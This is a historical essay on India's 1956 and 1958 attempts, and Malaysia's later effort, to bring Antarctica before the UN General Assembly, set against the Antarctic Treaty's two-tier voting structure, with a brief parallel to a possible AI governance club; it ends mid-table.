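# India's and Malaysia's challenges to the Antarctic Treaty states at the United Nations, and what they imply for an AI governance club

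## The Antarctic Treaty, its voting members and the UN agenda

Twelve states signed the Antarctic Treaty in Washington on 1 December 1959. It reserves Antarctica for peaceful use and sets aside the dispute over who owns the continent. Only some of its members take part in decisions, and most of the world's states have never joined. In 1956 and again in 1958, India asked the United Nations General Assembly, where every member state has one vote, to discuss Antarctica, but it withdrew both requests. Malaysia got the subject onto the Assembly's agenda in 1983 and argued for two decades that a small group of states should not govern a continent for everyone.

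An AI governance club would probably meet some of the same objections. In such a club, a limited group of states, chosen mainly for AI capability or alliance, sets rules that affect others. Both disputes are about legitimacy, meaning an institution's right to rule. A state can deny that right and still tolerate the institution in practice.

### The territorial claims

Seven states claim territory in Antarctica: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. When the UN General Assembly first debated the continent, Antigua and Barbuda's delegate listed the grounds for these claims (UN General Assembly, *Summary Record of the 42nd Meeting*, 1983). They include discovery, occupation, inheritance, nearness, administrative acts such as decrees and postage stamps, and the "sector principle", by which a state claims everything between two lines of longitude as far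 as the Pole. Argentina and Chile cite the oldest grounds, a papal bull of 1493 and the treaty by which Spain and Portugal then divided the new lands between them.

Australia, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom recognise one another's claims. But the British, Argentine and Chilean claims overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which extends towards South America. In 1947 and again in 1953, Britain invited Argentina and Chile to take the dispute to the International Court of Justice. Both refused, saying their sovereignty was too clear for any outsider to judge. Britain brought cases against them anyway, and the Court removed the cases from its list in March 1956.

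The United States and the Soviet Union made no territorial claims in Antarctica and recognised none. The American position dated from 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes argued that discovering land gave no valid title, even if a country formally took possession, unless it was then actually settled. Few Antarctic claims could have passed that test. But both powers reserved rights of their own, and according to the Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty (2020), the United States and Russia still maintain a "basis of claim".

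Any agreement about ownership therefore had to satisfy seven claimants, three of them at odds with each other, and two superpowers that rejected all seven claims while reserving the right to make their own. In 1948 the United States suggested that a group of countries hold Antarctica jointly, as a condominium or a trusteeship. In 1956 Walter Nash, who became New Zealand's prime minister the following year, suggested a form of UN trusteeship, and India's delegate suggested a version of it too.

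UN trusteeship is a system for administering territories on behalf of their inhabitants. The UN Charter of 1945 created it mainly for former League of Nations mandates and for lands taken from the defeated powers of the Second World War. A state, a group of states or the UN itself runs the territory under an agreement approved by the UN. The administrator reports to the UN, and the aim is self-government or independence. Antarctica had no inhabitants, so an administrator would have had nobody to hold it in trust for or eventually hand it over to. Anyone who applied the term to Antarctica was borrowing only the idea that whoever runs a territory must answer to the UN for it.

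### The twelve signatories and their treaty

Scientific cooperation led to the treaty. During the International Geophysical Year, a coordinated research programme that ran from July 1957 to December 1958, twelve states worked in Antarctica despite their disagreements over territory. They were the seven claimants, the United States, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. The United States invited the other eleven to talks in Washington, and the treaty they signed came into force on 23 June 1961, once all twelve had ratified it. Its text, in the United Nations' *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), has fourteen articles and applies to the area south of 60° south latitude. It bans military bases, weapons tests, nuclear explosions and the dumping of radioactive waste there.

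Article IV deals with the claims. Under its first paragraph, a claimant gives up none of the rights it had already asserted, a state with a basis for a claim (in practice the United States or the Soviet Union) does not give up that basis, and no state has to recognise another's position. Under the second paragraph, nothing a state does in Antarctica while the treaty is in force can support or weaken a claim, and no member may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

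For the signatories this was a clever way to stop quarrelling. It looks different to states outside the treaty, because a state that joins later must forgo any claim of its own while the treaty preserves seven older claims. A treaty formally binds only the states that join it, but under Article X the members undertake to make "appropriate efforts", consistent with the UN Charter, to ensure that "no one", including states that never signed, acts in Antarctica against the treaty's principles.

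On paper, joining the treaty is easier than getting a vote. Article XIII lets any member of the United Nations join, while a state outside the UN needs an invitation to which all the voting members consent. Article IX gives a vote to the twelve original members, which the treaty names. A state that joins later has a vote only "during such time as" it shows its interest in Antarctica by conducting "substantial scientific research activity there", such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. Members with a vote are called consultative parties. The others, called non-consultative parties, have accepted the treaty's duties but have no part in decisions made under it.

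Consultative parties have other powers besides the vote. Only they may appoint inspectors with access to every station on the continent. A measure takes effect only when all the consultative parties entitled to attend the meeting have approved it, so any one of them can block it. The Chilean international lawyer Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, calls this a de facto veto. Under Article XII, amendments to the treaty itself also need the agreement of every consultative party. A non-consultative party that fails to ratify such an amendment within two years of its entry into force counts as having withdrawn, so it must either accept rules it had no vote on or leave the treaty.

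Article XII lets any consultative party call a conference of all members to review the treaty, a concession that took effect in 1991, thirty years after the treaty came into force. A majority at the conference can approve an amendment if it includes a majority of the consultative parties, but the amendment takes effect only once every consultative party has ratified it.

Malaysia's delegate told the Assembly in 1983 that this amounted to a "two-tier membership structure, characterized by gross inequality". The basic description is hard to dispute, though how to judge the arrangement is less obvious. *Achieving Consultative Party Status*, a 2017 editorial in the research journal *Antarctic Science*, briefly defends the twelve founders on the grounds that they had already shown a significant interest in Antarctica when most of the world had not, and so "not unreasonably" took themselves to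 be the best placed to manage it. This argument from competence and effort explains why a research test might make sense for newcomers, but it explains less well why the founders never have to pass it again.

Under Article IX(2), a state that does substantial research in Antarctica "shall be entitled" to take part, and the text gives the existing consultative parties no explicit say over whether a newcomer gets a vote. In practice, they have decided each application by unanimous agreement since 1977, when Poland became the first later member to get a vote, after building a station. According to *Demonstration of “substantial research activity” to acquire consultative status* (2016), they have never agreed on a test of what "substantial" means, or on a procedure for checking whether a state that already has a vote still qualifies for it.

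### What a vote takes: the Czech case

Czechoslovakia joined the treaty on 14 June 1962, according to Masaryk University, whose scientists run the Czech polar programme. To join, a government only has to complete its own constitutional procedure and deposit a document with the United States government, which keeps the treaty's records.

For the next four decades Czech scientists worked from other countries' stations. Then the Czech Republic, which had taken over the membership in 1993, built its own twenty-person station on James Ross Island, off the Peninsula. Radio Prague International's *New Antarctic station puts Czech polar research on the map* reported that the station took six years to plan and cost 60 million crowns, then about 2.5 million US dollars. Crews built it over two southern summers, 2004–05 and 2005–06, and expeditions have gone there every summer since, according to the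 *Czech Republic Antarctic Station Catalogue* (2017) from COMNAP, the council of managers of national Antarctic programmes.

The Czech Republic also had to join the Madrid Protocol, the treaty's 1991 environmental protocol, which states have had to do since 1998 before they can get a vote. It joined in 2004. An applicant then sends evidence of its past and planned research to the United States, which circulates it, and the consultative parties decide at their annual meeting. They accepted the Czech case in Brussels in 2013, with effect from 1 April 2014. The Czech Ministry of Foreign Affairs names the station and continuous substantial research as the necessary conditions. The vote came almost 52 years after accession to the treaty and about eight years after the station was finished.

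The 2.5 million dollars covers only construction. A state must also pay for ships, salaries and an expedition every year. None of this is a great burden for a mid-sized European economy, but the recurring cost is probably the real obstacle for a poor state. Malaysia's delegate had this in mind when he said in 1983 that research on the required scale would be beyond the means of most states.

A station may not be a good measure of research. *Demonstration of "substantial research activity"* compared each country's Antarctic papers from 2011 to 2015 with the number of beds at its stations. The five most productive countries published between eight and 142 times as many papers per bed as the five least productive. The Netherlands has had a vote since 1990, and its researchers use British facilities. The study concluded that, based on their publications, Canada, Denmark and Switzerland might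 have a reasonable case for a vote without any station on land.

Canada applied for consultative status in 2021, and Russia and China questioned whether its research was substantial enough. According to Ferrada, its application became tied to that of Belarus, which was politically difficult to admit because it had supported Russia's invasion of Ukraine, a consultative party. Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord* reported that in May 2026 the consultative parties again failed to agree on either state, or on Türkiye. India, which had sent its first expeditions before it joined the treaty, gained a vote 24 days after joining in 1983. Scientific merit alone hardly explains the difference between India's wait and Canada's.

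The treaty now has 58 parties, according to *Parties* (Secretariat of the Antarctic Treaty). Of these, 29 are consultative parties (the original 12 and 17 added later) and 29 are non-consultative. Of the 193 members of the United Nations, 135 are outside the treaty.

### Getting an item onto the UN agenda

States without a vote under the treaty have an equal vote in the UN General Assembly, which made it the natural place to complain. To propose a new agenda item, one or more member states send the Secretary-General a written request and an explanatory memorandum. The request goes to the General Committee, the Assembly's steering body. Under the Assembly's *Rules of procedure*, the committee today consists of the President, twenty-one Vice-Presidents and the chairs of the six main committees. A state that made the request but has no seat on the committee may attend and argue for it, but not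 vote.

The General Committee can only recommend that the Assembly include the item, reject it, or leave it for a later session. The full Assembly then decides, normally by a simple majority of the states present and voting. This decision is called inscription, and a proposed item can fail at this stage before anyone has debated its substance. The Assembly usually sends an included item to one of its committees. From 1983 the item on Antarctica went to the First Committee, which handles political and security matters, under the title "Question of Antarctica" that India had used in the 1950s.

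Except on the UN's internal business, such as its budget, General Assembly resolutions are recommendations. They do not bind the treaty's members, and no majority in the Assembly, however large, can amend the treaty or add a consultative party to it. The Assembly can hold a public debate, ask the Secretary-General for a study and record how many states object.

That was apparently enough to worry Britain, Argentina and Chile. In 1956 the three were in a bitter dispute over the Peninsula, yet Howkins (2008), in *Defending polar empire*, found that they worked together to keep the continent off the Assembly's agenda. A debate might well have called their territorial claims into question before an audience that would soon include many more former colonies, though it would have taken no legal power from any of them.

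### Common heritage as the rival model

By the 1980s, the states challenging the Antarctic Treaty could propose governing Antarctica as the common heritage of mankind, the principle that an area belongs to no state and is managed for everyone. Lawyers differ over the full list of elements, but most include a ban on sovereignty claims, management through an international body, a share of the proceeds from the area's resources with special regard for poorer countries, and peaceful use only. Many add a duty to preserve the area for later generations.

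The standard text is the UN General Assembly's *Declaration of Principles Governing the Sea-Bed and the Ocean Floor* (1970). It applies the principle to the ocean floor "beyond the limits of national jurisdiction", bars states and persons from appropriating it, and provides for a later treaty to set up an international regime governing the use of its resources. The Assembly adopted it by 108 votes to none, with 14 abstentions, according to its voting record. The resolution was not legally binding, but the states that negotiated the United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea, adopted in 1982, wrote the principle into that treaty. A non-binding declaration could therefore lead in time to binding rules.

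The Antarctic Treaty already had some of this, since it reserves the continent for peaceful use and its preamble refers to "the interest of all mankind". It has no international body open to all states and no scheme for sharing proceeds. Ownership was a harder difference, because the seabed declaration covered only areas outside any state's jurisdiction, while seven states already claimed parts of Antarctica and Article IV did not require them to give up those claims.

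## India's 1956 request to the General Assembly

On 17 February 1956 Arthur Lall, India's permanent representative at the UN, asked the Secretary-General to place "The Question of Antarctica" on the provisional agenda of the General Assembly's next session. His request, the United Nations' *Letters dated 17 February 1956 addressed to the Secretary-General* (1956), is one page long. The session opened on 12 November, so the states with claims in Antarctica had almost nine months' notice, and they made full use of it.

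India had not yet said what it wanted the Assembly to decide, but promised an explanatory memorandum later. Meanwhile, Lall hinted to other Commonwealth delegations that India had some form of UN trusteeship in mind. Within a week Chilean newspapers were reporting that India meant to put Antarctica under trusteeship, and much of the early opposition was to that idea.

On 12 September India retreated by changing the item's title to "The Peaceful Utilization of Antarctica", which no longer implied that the continent's ownership was in question. In its memorandum of 16 October, India asked all states to use Antarctica only for peaceful purposes and to keep Cold War tensions out of it, and stressed the continent's influence on the world's climate. On 14 November, two days after the session opened, V. K. Krishna Menon withdrew the request on India's behalf before any vote.

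### India's reasons

The reaction in February seems to have surprised the Indian government. On 1 March its foreign secretary, the senior official in the foreign ministry, sent secret instructions to Indian missions in six cities on how to explain the request. The Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, has published the declassified instructions as *Telegram, from Foreign Secretary to Indian Embassies, 'The Question of Antarctica'* (1956).

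The ambassadors were to make four points. Antarctica had no population but might become a battlefield, which would be disastrous in the atomic age. Nuclear explosions there might harm the climate of the whole world. Several countries were already sending expeditions, and major conflicts might follow if matters were "left to drift" without international guidance. Finally, India thought a general debate would help, and did not want to censure anyone or take sides between rival claims.

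The telegram was secret, but it is only limited evidence of India's motives. The foreign secretary was telling ambassadors what to say to governments that were already annoyed, so he had every reason to make India's intentions sound harmless. The US State Department had no such reason, and it came to much the same view in a secret study attached to a paper by Boggs (1957), *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat (Boggs)*, which went to the planners of the White House's foreign policy council. The department traced India's interest "in large part" to concern that Antarctica might become an area of East–West tension and a nuclear testing site.

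India's worry about nuclear testing in Antarctica was reasonable. Britain tested nuclear weapons in Australia that year, and remote places make attractive test sites. Under some pressure from Australia, the State Department considered assuring India that the United States had no plans to test in Antarctica, but it never raised the matter with the US Atomic Energy Commission. This was probably a missed opportunity, since an assurance would have addressed India's most specific complaint without affecting any territorial claim.

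Historians also attribute the request to the broader aims of Jawaharlal Nehru, India's prime minister and foreign minister, who campaigned for disarmament and wanted newly independent countries to have a say in world affairs without joining either Cold War bloc. Most of the states claiming Antarctica were European powers or British dominions, so it's understandable that an Indian government would dislike the arrangement and that its opponents suspected an attack on colonialism. Another explanation was that India wanted the prestige of leading a debate. Some Indian diplomats suspected that Menon was behind the request.

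India never argued that the claims were leftovers of empire, and took care to avoid doing so, which makes it harder to read its request as anti-colonial. The foreign secretary told his ambassadors to assure the claimants that the move was "in no way against their interest". Lall's hint at trusteeship is the main evidence that India had more in mind. The record is consistent with India either hiding its aims or not having settled them.

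### What the opponents objected to

Chile answered first. The Wilson Center's *Message from Buenos Aires to Ministry of External Affairs, External Publicity Division* (1956) is an Indian digest of the Chilean press from late February. It reports that Chile's foreign minister had firmly rejected the idea and told the country's representatives in New York and New Delhi to do the same, because a debate would concern land under Chile's "unquestionable sovereignty". The newspaper *El Mercurio* cited Article 2(7) of the UN Charter, which bars the UN from intervening in matters essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction. It also asked what India would have said if Chile had proposed a UN trusteeship for Pondicherry or Goa, the French and Portuguese possessions that India wanted back.

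This was fair as a charge of inconsistency, since India would hardly have let the UN administer land it considered its own. But Chile's title was far from unquestionable, because Britain and Argentina claimed some of the same territory.

Argentina was quieter. In a telegram of 7 March, the Indian embassy in Buenos Aires reported a conversation with Castineiras, the undersecretary handling the matter (Wilson Center, *Telegram from Indian Embassy in Argentina on Antarctica Issue*, 1956). He said that such international discussions always brought in the Malvinas (Falkland Islands), which Argentina claims from Britain. He also worried that a debate might lead to a decision, as debates often do, and Argentina could not accept one that affected its sovereignty.

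The embassy thought domestic politics mattered as much as law. Juan Perón's government, which the army had overthrown the year before, had stirred up national feeling over the Malvinas and Antarctica. If the new government looked weak on either, its opponents would exploit the contrast, but if it defended the claims loudly, it might put off Britain and other rich countries whose money it needed. So Argentina preferred to "let sleeping dogs lie". Castineiras remarked that relations with Britain were now good and that the two countries would settle their differences in time.

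Archival references in Howkins show that British officials were writing minutes on the request by 20 February. One of their objections was that Antarctica had no inhabitants for a trusteeship to serve. The State Department's lawyers disagreed. In the study that Boggs circulated, the department found nothing in the Charter that excluded uninhabited land. Article 76 gives the first purpose of trusteeship as "to further international peace and security", which could justify a trusteeship in Antarctica. States could also place territory under the system voluntarily.

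The record suggests that Antarctica's lack of inhabitants was not Britain's main concern. In 1948 the United States proposed that it and the seven claimants administer Antarctica jointly. Only Britain and New Zealand accepted the plan as a basis for discussion. Australia, Argentina and Chile rejected it on grounds of sovereignty, France would not give up its own sovereignty, and Norway saw no need for the plan. Britain was therefore willing to consider sharing Antarctica with seven friendly governments, but was more reluctant to answer for it to the whole UN, which included the Soviet Union.

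Australia and New Zealand complained that India, a fellow member of the Commonwealth, had not consulted them. Their complaint had merit, because Lall had sent the letter two weeks before the foreign secretary's instructions of 1 March, which promised to consult interested parties "before matter develops" and singled out New Zealand as greatly concerned. Both governments also worried that a UN debate would give the Soviet Union a further opening to demand a part in governing Antarctica. Soviet scientists had just set up stations in the sector that Australia claimed, and American officials saw signs that they meant to stay.

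### How the opposition organised

Britain, Argentina and Chile were odd partners. Britain's court cases against the other two were still open at the time of Lall's letter and ended four weeks later. In April, an article in the *Diario de las Américas*, which Howkins cites, described Chile and Argentina as "en pie de guerra" (on a war footing) against the English.

The Commonwealth governments first asked India to withdraw the request, and India refused. After that Britain stayed in the background and let the Latin Americans lead the resistance. This was sensible, because Chile and Argentina were former colonies themselves. If Britain had led, the dispute would have looked like one between a former colony and its former ruler, and many delegations would have sided with India at once.

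The Latin American delegations met at the UN under Ecuador's ambassador, José Vicente Trujillo. Óscar Pinochet, a young Chilean diplomat, told them that the South American part of Antarctica lay inside the security zone of the Rio Treaty, the 1947 defence pact between the states of the Americas. That made Antarctica a matter for the whole region, including countries with no claim there, and the group decided to oppose India firmly. Chile's ambassador in New Delhi, Miguel Serrano, took the case to Nehru in person. Chilean and Australian diplomats also wrote to the South African government about the request.

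The United States stayed undecided for most of the year, though its general policy favoured letting India have its debate. Before the session, *Letter From the Assistant Secretary of State for International Organization Affairs (Wilcox)* recommended that the United States reaffirm its traditional view that putting an item on the agenda was not "intervention" under Article 2(7), and that it support adding items unless major national interests were at stake. Wilcox also warned that the United States was losing support among newly independent countries, and that voting against India would not help.

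But the United States relied on twenty Latin American votes for much else at the UN, including its effort to keep communist China out. Wilcox saw support for that effort shrinking. On 5 November the United States decided to oppose putting India's item on the agenda.

### Suez, Hungary and the withdrawal

British and French paratroops landed in Egypt that same day, in a war that the United States was trying to stop. Israel had invaded Egypt on 29 October, and Britain and France had joined the attack to take the Suez Canal. According to the United Nations' *Index to Proceedings* (1958), the Assembly met in emergency session on Suez from 1 to 10 November and in a second emergency session from 4 to 10 November. The second was about Hungary, where Soviet troops were crushing a revolt. The regular session opened two days after both ended.

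The Suez crisis did not help India's request, because the Latin Americans were leading the campaign against it and Suez did them no harm. If Britain had been leading the campaign, the crisis would have damaged it badly. The Assembly called for a ceasefire by 64 votes to five, and four of the five states against were Antarctic claimants: Australia, Britain, France and New Zealand. India sided with the majority and co-sponsored resolutions for a ceasefire and for the withdrawal of all foreign forces.

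India's response to the Soviet attack on Hungary weakened its position. It abstained on a vote to condemn the attack and opposed a resolution demanding that Soviet troops leave. Nehru criticised the Soviet Union more openly some weeks later, but too late to repair the damage before the General Assembly settled its agenda. Some governments already suspected that India's Antarctic request served Soviet interests, and these votes can only have strengthened their suspicion.

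Chile probably gained only a small advantage from having its delegate, Rudecindo Ortega, preside over both emergency sessions. Prince Wan Waithayakon of Thailand chaired the committee that handled India's item, and the opposition had formed long before the fighting began. A Santiago newspaper announced as early as 7 October that the UN would not discuss Antarctica.

Menon withdrew the item in the General Committee, as the United Nations' *General Committee, 107th Meeting* (1956) records. He said that a later session would be better because this one had a heavy agenda and exploration of Antarctica was still going on. He added that the rules did not let him carry the item over to the next provisional agenda, so he was withdrawing it "for the time being" and India would bring it up again. The chairman replied that the committee did not need to act.

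The agenda was heavy, but India was willing to add other subjects to it. At the same meeting Menon opposed postponing a draft convention on freedom of information. India also co-sponsored two items on South Africa, one of which had already taken up 71 meetings since 1946. South Africa's delegate objected to both under Article 2(7), the domestic jurisdiction provision that *El Mercurio* had used against India in February. He pointed out that India had recently said it could not support proposals that disregarded the sovereignty of member states. The committee recommended both items anyway, so an appeal to domestic jurisdiction evidently could not keep a subject off the agenda without enough votes.

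Both the American and the Indian accounts give a plainer reason for the withdrawal. According to the State Department, India gave up when it became clear that there might not be a majority for putting the item on the agenda. In *Telegram from Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to the India Embassy*, Dutt (1959) told India's ambassador in Buenos Aires that India had not pressed for a debate because of opposition, "particularly from Latin American countries".

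### Counting the votes

No vote took place, so any count is a reconstruction. The United Nations (1956) recorded 77 voting members when it admitted Morocco on 12 November. Morocco and Tunisia, which joined at the same meeting, brought the total to 79 by the time Menon spoke. India would have needed 40 votes if every member voted, and fewer if some abstained.

| Group | Members | Probable position |
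|---|---|---|
| Latin American states, including Argentina and Chile | 20 | Against |
| The other five claimants | 5 | Against |
| United States | 1 | Against |
| Asian and African states close to India on colonial questions | 25 | Mostly for |
| Soviet Union and its allies, and Yugoslavia | 10 | Probably for |
| Everyone else | 18 | Uncertain |

The study that Boggs circulated records the opposition of the Latin Americans, Britain, Australia, New Zealand and the United States. The other states' positions are guesses based on how they usually voted or what they stood to lose.

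If all 18 uncertain states had abstained, India would have won by 35 votes to 26. But ten of them belonged to NATO, the Western military alliance, and if those ten had voted with the United States and Britain, India would have lost by 36 to 35. India could not be sure of its own 35 votes either. They included Iran, Iraq, Pakistan, the Philippines and Thailand, which all had defence pacts with Western powers, and India would have had one vote fewer for each of them that stayed away.

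On these numbers, the vote would have been close, and India would more likely have lost it. That fits the cautious American wording that there "might not" be a majority. The American decision mattered so much because the Latin American countries were too few to keep an item off the agenda by themselves. They had made up a third of the Assembly until December 1955, when sixteen countries joined at once, according to the United Nations list of members by year. By November 1956 they made up only a quarter. They needed the United States mainly because its allies might vote the same way.

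The claimants had less to fear from losing than their efforts suggest. A trusteeship agreement needed a two-thirds majority in the Assembly, and the 26 probable opponents would be only one vote short of blocking it if all 79 members voted. The UN also could not impose a trusteeship without the consent of the states directly concerned. The risk in November was that once the Assembly had debated Antarctica, it could do so every year.

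### Did the proposal or the opposition matter more?

Howkins argues that the opposition to India's proposal mattered more to Antarctic history than the proposal itself. He sees the joint resistance of Britain, Argentina and Chile as a precedent for the 1959 treaty. Latin American opposition also helped prevent an anti-imperial coalition from forming over Antarctica.

The three rivals had cooperated before. In November 1955 the Foreign Office (1955) noted that Britain had arranged "as in past years" to renew naval declarations with Argentina and Chile, which kept the naval balance in the Antarctic as it was. Chile had also proposed freezing the dispute over claims, and by 1950 it was discussing a draft with Britain and the United States. In 1956 the three rivals gained a common opponent that was not a claimant, and a new common interest in keeping decisions about Antarctica away from the UN.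 This cooperation was easier than the kind the treaty would require, because all three could oppose a debate without conceding anything to one another.

Howkins's point about the coalition is better supported. At the meeting where Menon withdrew the Antarctic item, El Salvador's delegate supported India's two items on South Africa and welcomed a debate on British rule in Cyprus, although his government belonged to the bloc that had opposed India on Antarctica. Latin American states were willing to vote against colonial powers, but Argentina and Chile saw their Antarctic claims as part of their own struggle against British colonialism. An appeal to anti-colonial feeling could not unite them with India while India seemed to threaten those claims.

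Other accounts treat India's proposal as a model for the treaty. The treaty's peaceful-use rule and ban on nuclear explosions match India's two main requests, and parts of its preamble resemble the Indian memorandum. These similarities do not prove that India influenced the treaty, because the American plans of 1948 already included duties to maintain peace and security, and the scientists of the International Geophysical Year were already working across the boundaries of territorial claims.

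The American planning papers of May 1957 are better evidence that India's ideas had some effect. The State Department had helped to keep India's item off the agenda, but it was now studying trusteeship itself. It listed as one advantage that a trusteeship would "reduce appreciably" the concern of India and others about military and nuclear use. It also considered joint rule by the United States and the seven claimants, and expected India to attack that as an attempt to shut out all other countries. American officials were thus taking Indian objections into account when they compared ways to run the continent, though their overriding aim was to keep it under friendly control and exclude the Soviet Union.

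Under the draft policy in the same papers, the United States would wait until 1959 to claim territory, but would announce its claims immediately if UN action on Antarctica appeared imminent. India wanted a debate to calm the rivalry, but the debate might therefore have set off a new round of claims. The planners expected India to try again at the 1957 session, but it waited until 1958, when the United States was already preparing a conference of the twelve states working in Antarctica.

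## India's 1958 request and the twelve-nation conference

When India returned to the General Assembly in July 1958, the United States was already arranging a conference on Antarctica without it. On 24 March the State Department had sent eleven governments a note proposing a treaty to keep the continent peaceful. Formal invitations followed in early May, and all eleven accepted. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958), American planners wanted to include nations with a "direct and substantial interest", which the United States judged in its invitations by their Antarctic work during the International Geophysical Year.

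Eisenhower (1958) announced the plan on 3 May in his *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*. He said that Antarctica should be used only for peaceful purposes and not become "an object of political conflict", and that all nations should be free to do science there. This was most of what India had asked for in 1956. India and the United States now disagreed mainly about who should write the rules.

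### The American note and the Soviet question

India received a copy of an American note about the conference from the British government. Subimal Dutt, India's foreign secretary, found this "rather extraordinary" and tried to work out the reason in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Note from the United States* (1958), dated 4 May. He reasoned that Britain could not have passed the note on without American knowledge or consent, so the Americans must have been content for India to read it. But he presumed that they did not want to recognise that India had any interest in Antarctica, and that they thought the note's fourth paragraph ruled out consulting India. In his view, the Commonwealth connection let them inform India without consulting it.

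Dutt was guessing, and wrote "presumably". Britain may also have had its own motive. Australia and New Zealand had complained in 1956 that India acted without consulting its Commonwealth partners, so it would have been awkward for Britain to withhold the plan from India two years later. Either way, India learned of the plan without being part of it.

The Soviet Union then informally asked India what it would think of a Soviet proposal to invite India to the conference. The Soviet government had its own reasons for asking, as it was the only communist state among the twelve and most of the others were American allies. On 18 June, Dutt (1958) advised in *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt to Prime Minister Nehru* that India "need not show any anxiety" to take part in the limited conference, and could tell the Soviet government so. India would instead put Antarctica on the agenda of the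 next General Assembly.

Dutt added that the defence minister, V. K. Krishna Menon, wanted the matter taken to the UN. Menon had withdrawn the 1956 request, and Dutt's statement is direct evidence of his part in the 1958 decision, beyond the suspicions of other diplomats.

Nobody had offered India a seat, so India did not turn one down. The Soviet Union could propose an invitation, but the United States was the host and had just avoided even writing directly to Delhi. Seeking an invitation would also have weakened India's case, since a government that asks to join a select group finds it harder to argue that the group is too small. By not seeking one, India gave up whatever chance of a seat the Soviet offer held.

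### The memorandum of 15 July

Arthur Lall submitted India's new request on 15 July under the original title, "The question of Antarctica". He attached an explanatory memorandum, whereas in 1956 India had taken eight months to supply one. The text, in the United Nations' *The Question of Antarctica* (1958), is about two pages long.

India began by saying that Antarctica, which covered about six million square miles, had strategic, climatic and geophysical significance for the whole world. People believed it had considerable mineral wealth, and its coastal waters held important food resources. Faster communications were giving it practical importance for "the welfare and progress of all nations". The number of observation posts there had more than doubled under the Geophysical Year programme.

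The longest passage was about climate. Scouting flights had shown that the interior was probably a dome of ice about 14,000 feet high, and India argued that cold air flowing from it affected weather all over the world. If the ice melted, the sea would rise by "something over a hundred feet". India acknowledged that these findings were preliminary, but they gave a country with no Antarctic station a reason to care about what happened there. *Cold Calculations*, a history of the treaty's nuclear clauses, reports that Indian officials feared nuclear explosions might dislodge the polar ice and change the weather enough to stop the monsoon, on which India depends.

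India's environmental worries may have been exaggerated, but others evidently shared them. American officials had dismissed them in 1956 as lacking any known scientific support. Yet in the spring of 1958 the US secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told his British counterpart that thermonuclear activity might melt enough Antarctic ice to raise the seas by twenty to thirty feet.

From all this India concluded that the subject was important to "the international community as a whole and not merely for certain countries". It asked the Assembly to call on all states to agree to three things:

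- to use Antarctica solely for peaceful purposes;
- not to use it in any way that would create or worsen world tensions;
- not to extend existing tensions to it.

India also wanted an assurance that nobody's activities there would harm the climate or other natural conditions.

The memorandum said that India's "limited purpose" could be achieved without any nation renouncing the rights or sovereignty it claimed, so far as these were consistent with the UN Charter. It did not mention trusteeship, which had caused so much trouble in 1956, or ask for a share of the minerals. It said that only "the world community as a whole" could take the action India proposed.

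That last step is the weakest part of the argument. If events in Antarctica affect everyone's weather, every state has good reason to want a say, or at least protection from harm, but it does not follow that only the whole world can act. The states able to reach the continent could keep it peaceful by agreeing among themselves, and a promise from a country with no ships in the region would have added little at the time. India's better point was that other states might later acquire the means to go there, and an agreement among twelve would not bind them.

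Dutt replied more directly to the American selection of states in his telegram to the Indian embassy in Buenos Aires, writing that it was not reasonable to infer that only the countries active in Antarctica during the Geophysical Year had a direct interest in it. The archive dates the telegram 14 July 1959, but July 1958 is more likely, since Dutt cited the 1956 request to show that the proposal was not new, did not mention a second request, and treated Latin American acceptance of the American invitation as recent.

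If so, the telegram went out a day before Lall's letter, and it was not quite candid. Dutt wanted the embassy to tell Argentina and Chile that India would keep the discussion to "possibilities of investigation and research and such like matters", and he said India had no precise plan. The next day India asked the Assembly to call on every state to accept limits on how it used the continent.

### The withdrawal in September

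The General Committee reached India's item on 17 September. Its record, published by the United Nations (1958), covers Menon's statement in one paragraph. He said India was still convinced that the UN needed to discuss Antarctica, but would withdraw the item and reintroduce it at the fourteenth session, in 1959. He said it would be more appropriate to wait because the current session had a heavy agenda and a conference of twelve nations, "not including India", was going to discuss the question. Nobody replied, and the committee moved on to the item on Algeria.

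By September, India was giving two reasons to wait, a heavy agenda and the coming conference, and neither was new. Menon had also cited a heavy agenda in 1956, when he likewise promised that India would come back. The United States had invited the eleven other governments to the conference two months before India made its request, and the conference was one of India's reasons for making it. It is hard to see why it had become a reason to wait, unless India had decided to see what the twelve would produce or had again found too little support.

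The rest of the meeting suggests that India's problem was a lack of support, though there is no vote count to prove it. France objected to a debate on Algeria under Article 2(7), and South Africa made the same objection to two items about itself, but the committee still recommended debating all three. Indonesia's delegate said that twenty-four states had requested the Algerian item, whereas India had proposed the Antarctic item alone.

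The same committee also recommended a debate on the peaceful use of outer space, another region without inhabitants. The American and Soviet delegates argued over how to word the item, but both were willing to discuss it, and there were no claimants to offend. India's item lacked a great power that wanted the debate, and it had determined opponents in Latin America. Given the committee's support for the outer space debate, India's subject was hardly too remote or too technical for the Assembly.

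### Why India did not return

India had promised to bring the item back in 1959 but did not. In a three-sentence minute of 11 August, Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt advised against including Antarctica "as a specific item" (Dutt, 1959, *Note by Foreign Secretary Subimal Dutt on Antarctica*). He wrote that the South American countries, particularly Chile and Argentina, were very sensitive about it and that India would "needlessly be antagonizing them". He was content for India to propose two other subjects, after consulting Menon.

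The word "needlessly" suggests that Dutt saw little left to gain. The United States had publicly accepted that Antarctica should be peaceful, and India had twice failed even to get the subject debated. Another attempt would probably have lost India goodwill among twenty Latin American delegations whose votes it wanted on other questions. This is one official's advice and may not be the whole explanation, but it fits what Dutt had said about the 1956 withdrawal.

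The timing made the decision a bigger sacrifice than it may have looked. The fourteenth session overlapped with the Washington conference, which ran from 15 October to 1 December 1959. A debate in those weeks would have let the states left out comment on the treaty while the twelve were still negotiating it. It would also have confronted Argentina and Chile while their governments were deciding how far to compromise over their claims, and they would surely have resisted even harder than before.

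### India's demands and the treaty

The treaty included much of what India had asked for since 1956, but in almost every case at least one country at the conference also wanted it.

| What India asked for | What the treaty contained | Who else wanted it |
|---|---|---|
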